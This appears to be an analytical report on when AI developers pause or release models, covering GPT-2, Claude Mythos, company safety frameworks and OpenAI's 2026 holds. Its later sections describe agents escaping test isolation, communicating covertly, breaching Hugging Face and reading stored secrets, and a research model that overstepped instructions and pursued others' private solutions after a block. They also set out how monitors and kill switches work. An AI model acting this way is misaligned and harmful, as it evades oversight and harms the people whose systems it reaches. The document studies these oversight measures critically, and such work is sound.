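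The step-down conditions were much weaker than the design. In February OpenAI set no conditions and only promised further discussion. In May it published a list of factors, and in August it announced a default plan to release the full model.

The burden of proof also shifted during those months, without any announcement. OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage had explained the original hold by saying they were not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad, as VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported. By August, OpenAI planned to release the full model unless it found a reason not to, so doubt now favored release instead of delay. Middlebury's propaganda experiment was arguably the kind of partner finding that OpenAI had said might change the plan, but the plan did not change.

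Releasing the full GPT-2 model in November was still the right decision. Others had published larger language models since August, so withholding it protected almost nobody. OpenAI said as much, and explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case, so the last few weeks of the delay had little to do with safety.

The delay did little direct harm. Researchers and small companies waited nine months for the best version but had a usable one throughout, and some of OpenAI's partners probably did work that would not otherwise have happened. Lawfare credited the sharing arrangement with reducing the advantage that closed publication gives large institutions over small ones. The delay did more harm to the credibility of later warnings.

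### The charge of crying wolf

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. People on both sides of the debate soon used the comparison.

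Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, had already written in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that he felt "we were played". Two months after the announcement, Anthropic put a Mythos model with added safeguards on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all worked on the GPT-2 announcement before joining Anthropic. He accused them of running the same "scare, hype, release" play for seven years.

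He is right about the incentive. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. But a developer that sincerely holds back a model, builds safeguards and then releases it follows the same sequence as one that only wants attention. Anthropic had said in April that it would try out safeguards on a less risky model and then make models like Mythos widely available. The June release therefore can't show that the warning was false. Testing whether the safeguards work would give better evidence.

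The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* used the same history to defend the new warning, arguing that this time there was evidence. In tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks and its predecessor produced two. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had early access and found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, although against weak defences. By February 2019, no outside body had tested GPT-2. The Decoder also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz but expected that Anthropic's caution was warranted.

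In a Hacker News discussion of GPT-2 started by AbuAssar (2026), a commenter drew the opposite contrast. He argued that caution was fairer in 2019 because nobody then knew what fluent machine text would do, whereas people now understand the social effects of better models. That is a reasonable defence of OpenAI but a poor argument about Mythos, where the worry was hacking.

Both uses of the episode assume that the GPT-2 warning proved false, but the evidence from 2019 is too weak to establish that. During the hold, only OpenAI and its partners had the full model, so the absence of misuse could not show that the full model was safe. The monitoring also covered mainly public forums. Solaiman and colleagues say that state-backed groups were the most likely to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to observe, and that several governments had experimented with it.

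Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that amateurs are misusing the model and a 10% chance that a state is, and that monitors would notice 90% of amateur efforts but only 10% of state efforts. If the monitors find nothing, the probability of amateur misuse falls to about 1%, but the probability of state misuse falls only to about 9%.

In hindsight, the warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, or close to one, since The Decoder reports that the harms OpenAI feared never materialised. That doesn't make the hold a mistake, because the cost-loss rule allows a precaution with little downside against an unlikely danger. OpenAI's error was giving no way to test its warning. If it had said in February what finding would show that the worry was misplaced, anyone could have checked for it in November, and Marcus and his opponents would have had a settled case to argue from.

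## Company safety frameworks and the "cannot rule out" rule

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it had no written rule for when to withhold or release a model. Several leading developers now publish safety frameworks that settle some of these questions in advance. In these frameworks, a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each and describes how it will test for them. It also lists the safeguards it must have in place before releasing a model that crosses a threshold or, at the highest thresholds, before developing the model any further.

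### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes a known route to severe harm much easier, and a model at the Critical threshold opens an unprecedented route.

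| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
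| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or for several months produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must protect any High model against theft during development, and High models in biology and cybersecurity also need safeguards against misuse before release. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it had not decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the rule is to halt further development of such a model until OpenAI has specified them. This is a severe response, but OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending it. OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*.

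OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company has to agree, so the executives who answer for a delayed product also decide whether the evidence justifies the delay.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on legal requirements in California and the European Union and called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards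 for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025, gives earlier notice by pairing capability thresholds with alert thresholds, which are lower scores on early-warning tests. Google sets each alert threshold low enough to catch a model that might reach the capability threshold before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the capability threshold, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. If that alert was false, the response took little more than staff time. Google is less definite about stronger responses. If its available safeguards aren't enough, it may put release or development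 on hold.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a major rewrite, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for ordinary models and ASL-3 for the first dangerous ones.

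The "cannot rule out" rule comes from a change Anthropic made in October 2024. Until then, the company had relied on tests specified in advance and cleared any model that scored below the line. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it replaced those tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The burden of proof therefore moved to those who wanted to release the model.

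The protection this offers depends on how hard testers try to draw out a model's full ability, because a low score on a weak test is little evidence of safety. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests during the policy's first year had lacked basic techniques for doing so, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The threshold for them was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 reached this threshold, but it could not rule that out, as it had done for every earlier model. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times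 as high as those with only the internet. The trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans in a laboratory.

Anthropic added filters that screened conversations with Claude Opus 4 in real time for a narrow set of weapons topics, and more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal. It left Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, at ASL-2. Anthropic called the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 precautionary and provisional, and said it would keep testing whether the model needed them at all.

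About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. This argument is reasonable for novices asking about weapons, but Anthropic's decision to ease the standard days before first having to meet it invites suspicion that the deadline influenced the argument.

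OpenAI used the same reasoning in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and complete tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring every conversation automatically, and acting against accounts that broke the rules.

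In February 2026, OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Again, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. It added monitoring, sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model, and set up a way for verified security professionals to get fuller access. They needed this because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers and can therefore trigger false alarms.

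The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of applying only part of its rule. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework also lists safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI replied that this applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, and conceded that its wording was ambiguous. The framework mentions such autonomy in its account of the danger but not in its list of required safeguards, so the critics' reading fits the text better. Treating a model "as High" guarantees less protection if the developer can still choose which High safeguards apply.

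All three models went on sale. The rule triggered access restrictions, which are a small enough burden to justify at a modest probability of danger. In the earlier worked example, they became worthwhile at a probability of 3.6%, whereas a training halt required 56%. A developer could truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" at either figure. The phrase is therefore a good reason to add filters but a poor reason to halt training, unless the possible loss is far greater than in the example.

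The rule will probably apply more often as testing gets harder. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (2026) lists limits of its assessment, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

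### Can the rule run backwards?

If being unable to rule out a danger is enough to impose safeguards, good evidence of safety should be enough to lift them. The only randomized trial of AI assistance for novices in a physical laboratory shows how much evidence that would take. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. The trial ran from June to August 2025, just after Anthropic activated ASL-3.

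Of the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. Taken alone, this suggests a false alarm, but the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The main result is also weak, because only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates. The trial is therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing novices' success rate or nearly tripling it. The large effect in Anthropic's planning trial also falls within that range, although the two trials measured different things.

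If AI made no difference and 6.6% of both groups succeeded, a trial would need roughly 900 novices, about six times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of ruling out even a doubling of the success rate. The models would be out of date by the time those novices were recruited, as the models of mid-2025 already are. This trial also does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same help. It gives good reason to doubt that written tests predict laboratory success, but it would not satisfy a rule that requires the developer to exclude the danger.

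Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have relaxed its biology safeguards because of this or any other finding. Anthropic now says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections, which began as a provisional measure, and that, although details may change, they will stay "equally or more robust" over time. More than a year after introducing these safeguards, the company was still trying to strengthen them. In October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported on an automated system for finding ways around the filters, which the company had compared with the efforts of outside researchers it paid to do the same between April and September.

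The existing relaxations are for particular users. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters, and OpenAI's scheme does much the same for security professionals. These exemptions reduce the harm a false alarm does to researchers without requiring anyone to prove the alarm false, and a developer can cancel an exemption if the user abuses it.

OpenAI's written framework allows it to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. It has published no equivalent provision for loosening requirements when it finds that a suspected danger never existed.

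In practice, companies have tended to relax their responses by revising the thresholds that trigger them. Anthropic's original policy treated an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for ASL-3. In 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint that prompted only more testing and faster preparation, because it had come to believe that the ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify ASL-3. That may well be right, and a developer should revise a threshold that it learns is in the wrong place. But a developer can also revise a threshold because its next model is about to cross it. Outsiders can distinguish the two only if the developer publishes the evidence that changed its mind, ideally before it has a model near the threshold.

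A short step-down condition for biology could have the developer state the largest increase in novices' success it would tolerate, and lift the filters for a given model if a large enough trial ruled out a greater increase. Given the numbers above, such a trial would cost much more than keeping the filters, which is probably why nobody has done this.

### How firm the commitments are

Most companies keep more discretion than OpenAI and Anthropic did in these three cases. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score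 54%, so the companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices.

Stelling and colleagues think a developer that can't bring its safeguards up to the required standard should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can. Most of the twelve companies say only that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and they often don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. The strongest of the graduated responses therefore has no defined trigger. Every company also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and without a stated limit it is hard to show that a company has exceeded it.

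These scores cover what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and they depend on the graders' judgment. A company with a vague framework may still stop when something frightens its staff. But the frameworks are gaining legal force. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The law may encourage companies to make their promises vaguer, because vague promises are harder to break.

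In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues also reported that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Two months later, the highest-scoring company made the largest such change.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In its first policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The pledge applied regardless of what anyone else was doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it.

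Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

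The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will publish a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. Its commitment to delay applies only in relation to its competitors.

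| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay if necessary |
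| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means that the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but had not crossed that threshold would trigger none of the promised delays. It would get protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the research threshold again and said it had been difficult to define.

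The change also reversed the burden of proof. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had to stop if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate, so uncertainty favoured a pause. Now it has to stop only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are careful, so uncertainty about competitors favours continuing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good. The written condition is looser than that, since a competitor only has to be close.

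The collective action argument is strongest for misuse, since a pause at Anthropic prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. It is weaker for accidents inside Anthropic, because a pause removes the whole risk that Anthropic's next model escapes control, whatever other companies do. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional pledge to pause for that risk and made only the rest of its pledge depend on what competitors do.

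Much of the criticism concerned trust. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions allowed for changes if other developers did not adopt similar limits, but some of its employees had told outsiders that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still credited the company for saying so openly, which he thought better than quietly breaking the pledge later or changing the policy just before a release.

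After readers questioned the wording of its policy, Anthropic revised it in April 2026 to make it clearer that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit. The current policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies. In November, the company delayed the release of new models and the start of a training run, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An outsider reading the policy could not have predicted the November delay or held Anthropic to it.

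## OpenAI's pauses and restarts in 2026

OpenAI put at least nine holds on its own work in 2026, ranging from a pause in staff use of one model to an 11-day stop in training its most capable models. Most followed something a model had done. Only the August holds on Astra, a flagship model then in development, came from a capability threshold that OpenAI had written down in advance.

In the table, inference means running a model to get output. A reinforcement learning (RL) run is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, often while using software tools. An agent is a model that uses such tools to carry out a task on its own.

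| Dates in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | What ended it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July, when OpenAI disclosed it | A long-running research model overstepped its instructions | Staff access to the model | Not stated | New monitoring did well in a replay of past misbehaviour | Not published |
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken over a shared software server | Cybersecurity tests | Not stated | OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked known flaws | About 2 days |
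| From 20 July | Agents had broken into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face | Frontier-model research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Some work, on a restricted route that OpenAI soon opened | Each kind of work resumed when it met new security rules | Over 5 weeks for some work |
| 23–29 July | The same incident | All work on the research model mainly responsible, and on its relatives | Work on other models, under the new rules | Nothing announced | Open |
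| Two weeks between 20 July and 18 August | The same incident | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Runs that tested the new safeguards, and some other research | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | 2 weeks |
| Until 28 August | The same incident, and early signs of Astra's abilities | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements took effect | Start not published |
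| 7 August–1 September | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Astra work that did, and work on other models | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release | 25 days, longer for some small runs |
| 20 September–1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Work on less capable models | OpenAI tested its defences and repaired them | 11 days |
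| Reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | A public release planned for October | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### The long-running model

The earliest pause was on a research model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff were using the model under monitoring when it began to go beyond its instructions. It had been told to share some results only on the company's internal Slack, but it posted them on a public website because the instructions for the contest it was entering called for that. In another task, it kept trying to get other entrants' private solutions after a security control had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour, so the company paused access.

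OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, since each action can look harmless on its own. It then replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access after this test.

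This was a sensible step-down condition because it tested the safeguards against the failures that had caused the hold. But OpenAI published no numbers, and some of the misses sound worse than "low severity". In one, the model tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason. OpenAI also noted that the model might not misbehave the same way twice, so a session could look clean in the replay only because the model did not repeat the misbehaviour.

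The pause could not undo the effects of the public post. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries in the contest cited it.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. On the same day, its security staff linked its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained the next day that it had left its deployment safeguards off during the test that led to the break-in because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack. OpenAI's evidence for lifting the earlier pause covered only ordinary use by staff.

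### The alerts before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. They were taking a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI did not stop the agents in response, and the leaders who later handled the incident did not know how significant the messages were.

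On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using a shared software server to communicate and to probe the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The breach of Hugging Face began two weeks later.

The June alert was true, and the responders understood much of what it meant, but they had no rule stating which behaviour required a stop. Anyone who wanted to interrupt the test therefore had to prove that it was necessary, and it was not enough to show that an agent had left its assigned task if it had not yet harmed anybody. Pausing the test would have delayed some measurements by a few days at most.

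The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Within about a day, the agents had reached the internet again by another route.

OpenAI had made the restart depend on repairing known flaws, but it had not established why the agents kept looking for new ones. The investigation found part of the reason. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that had a great deal of time but could not solve a task went looking for the answer elsewhere. Removing the apparently impossible tasks, or shortening the time allowed, would have been a much smaller measure than ending the tests.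 OpenAI learned about the problem too late to take either step, because nobody had used the two-day stop to analyse the agents' behaviour.

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert that led to the discovery until 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's storage and gained control of part of its research infrastructure.

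### The stops in July and August

OpenAI's response was much broader than anything it had done in June. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running and temporarily shut down the service that gave models a computer to work on during training. It also paused all frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon opened a restricted route for running code, then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could safely resume. On 26 August, some of that work was still waiting for upgrades.

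This reversed the burden of proof. In June, somebody had to show that a test was dangerous enough to stop, whereas now each piece of work had to meet the new security requirements before it could resume. Reviewing each piece separately also let OpenAI restart the safest work within days without deciding about the rest.

OpenAI treated the model mainly responsible for the breach more severely. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving it and its close relatives, and two days later OpenAI stopped work on models derived from it. It locked away the weights and restricted access to them. On 29 July, it found and shut down another copy from the same family that had been running with little traffic. A company must know where every copy of a model is running to halt it everywhere, and OpenAI still did not know this after nearly a week of trying.

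OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and did not answer reporters who asked when it had begun, Shepparton News reported. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI was also unclear about what triggered the pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. Both statements can be true if the incident exposed weaknesses that Astra's growing abilities made more dangerous. But without a stated trigger, outsiders can't tell what would cause OpenAI to pause training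 again.

The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold longer. OpenAI said it would first use smaller training runs and tests to check the models' behaviour, confirm that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August, two days after writing that the run was still on hold. It said the new safety and security requirements were now in place, but did not say what the smaller runs had found or what finding would have extended the hold. The missing evidence matters most for this hold because the run was meant to produce OpenAI's most capable models.

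### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which a model can attack many well-defended systems without a person guiding it. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

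OpenAI's response was milder than the development halt its framework prescribed for Critical models. It paused only the Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. Work that met them continued, with monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, a significant amount of Astra work was still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research into the secure environments first.

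In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI designated the model Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the framework's halt on Critical models never took effect. OpenAI can fairly reply that it had acted 25 days earlier, on suspicion alone, and that a complete halt would have stopped the safety work as well. But the company chose when to make the designation, and it could have avoided the halt, the strictest measure in its framework, by waiting until its safeguards were ready.

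The evidence for the designation was reasonably strong. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the training data. It built a new test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did much better than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described only these two in detail, so OpenAI seems to have leaned towards caution.

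To release Astra, OpenAI had to show that criminals could not easily misuse it and that it would not carry out attacks nobody had asked for. OpenAI reported these results, all from its own tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of forbidden hacking requests that try to evade the safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | None |

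OpenAI also tested what Astra did after an automatic reviewer rejected one of its actions, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

The test in the second row of the table responds directly to what happened in July, since OpenAI built it from ExploitGym's hardest tasks. The improvement is large, but the strength of a zero result as evidence depends heavily on the number of attempts, which OpenAI did not give in its announcement. If it ran 100 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean hundreds of attempted attacks across many thousands of training runs. A test modelled on the last incident is also a weak guide to future ones, which OpenAI had acknowledged a week earlier might not resemble it.

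The refusal figure is less reassuring on its own, since 8.5% of the forbidden requests still got past the model's training. OpenAI relies on separate filters to catch many of those, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It also planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, then to security professionals in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, so defenders would bear much of the burden of false alarms.

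### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI took days or weeks to decide on and lift the holds described so far. In August, it also set a rule for single alerts, which has to work much faster.

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which review the model's available reasoning and its tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

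OpenAI clarified in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the second half-hour starts when the teams receive the page. So in the slowest case OpenAI plans for, an agent could continue for about an hour after the system first detected something. The long-running model took about an hour to find a way out of its restricted environment, so an agent at least as capable could do a lot in that time.

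The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In June, the on-call staff confirmed that the agents were misusing the server and let them carry on. The new rule would have required a pause, because the alert was not false. On 19 July, if the 12:03 alert had been classed as highest priority, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. It is doubtful that the alert would have been classed that way, because it concerned unusual account activity and nobody at first connected it to a break-in.

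OpenAI had still not settled some important details. The teams are "expected" to pause, and OpenAI did not specify what happens if the research team thinks an alert is false and the security team disagrees. In August it said it was still working out who could stop a run, who could approve restarting it and which behaviour required escalation. It was also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered a page.

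Monitoring at this level adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers, although the figure varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI requires it for RL training and tests that involve tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. In effect, OpenAI has made monitoring, the mildest of its graduated responses, permanent for its most capable models.

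When a monitor stops ordinary work by mistake, what happens next depends on the model and how it is being used. For the long-running model, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can review what happened and continue if the alarm was false. With Astra, a user of ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may have to review the action before the work goes on. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that this could happen to legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Letting users overrule the monitor makes a false alarm much less disruptive, but it relies on the judgment of a person who wants the task finished.

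### How fast OpenAI can stop a model

OpenAI's main evidence that the new monitoring works is a replay of the July incident. It reported that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The teams would then have had half an hour to clear the alert or pause the test, which would probably have prevented the breach.

However, OpenAI had improved its monitor during the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so detecting that incident in the replay was an easier test than the monitor will face in future. The monitor's detection rate on misbehaviour that its designers had never seen would be more informative, but OpenAI has not given that figure with the replay.

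A delay remains between deciding to stop a job and stopping it. On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central system called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. When a researcher or a monitoring system cancels the permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay comes from storing permissions temporarily to cope with the number of requests, and OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests.

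This solves part of the problem that OpenAI had in July, when it was still finding copies of a banned model after nine days. It also lets a monitor trigger a stop without waiting for a person, which can avoid the half-hour for deciding. But the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives, so this does not help with undetected problems.

OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate for any of these systems. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that the company had not disclosed how often it had used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those interventions followed false alerts, and that it had released no independent measurements of the system's speed. OpenAI has said only that its first safeguards for the long-running model were deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

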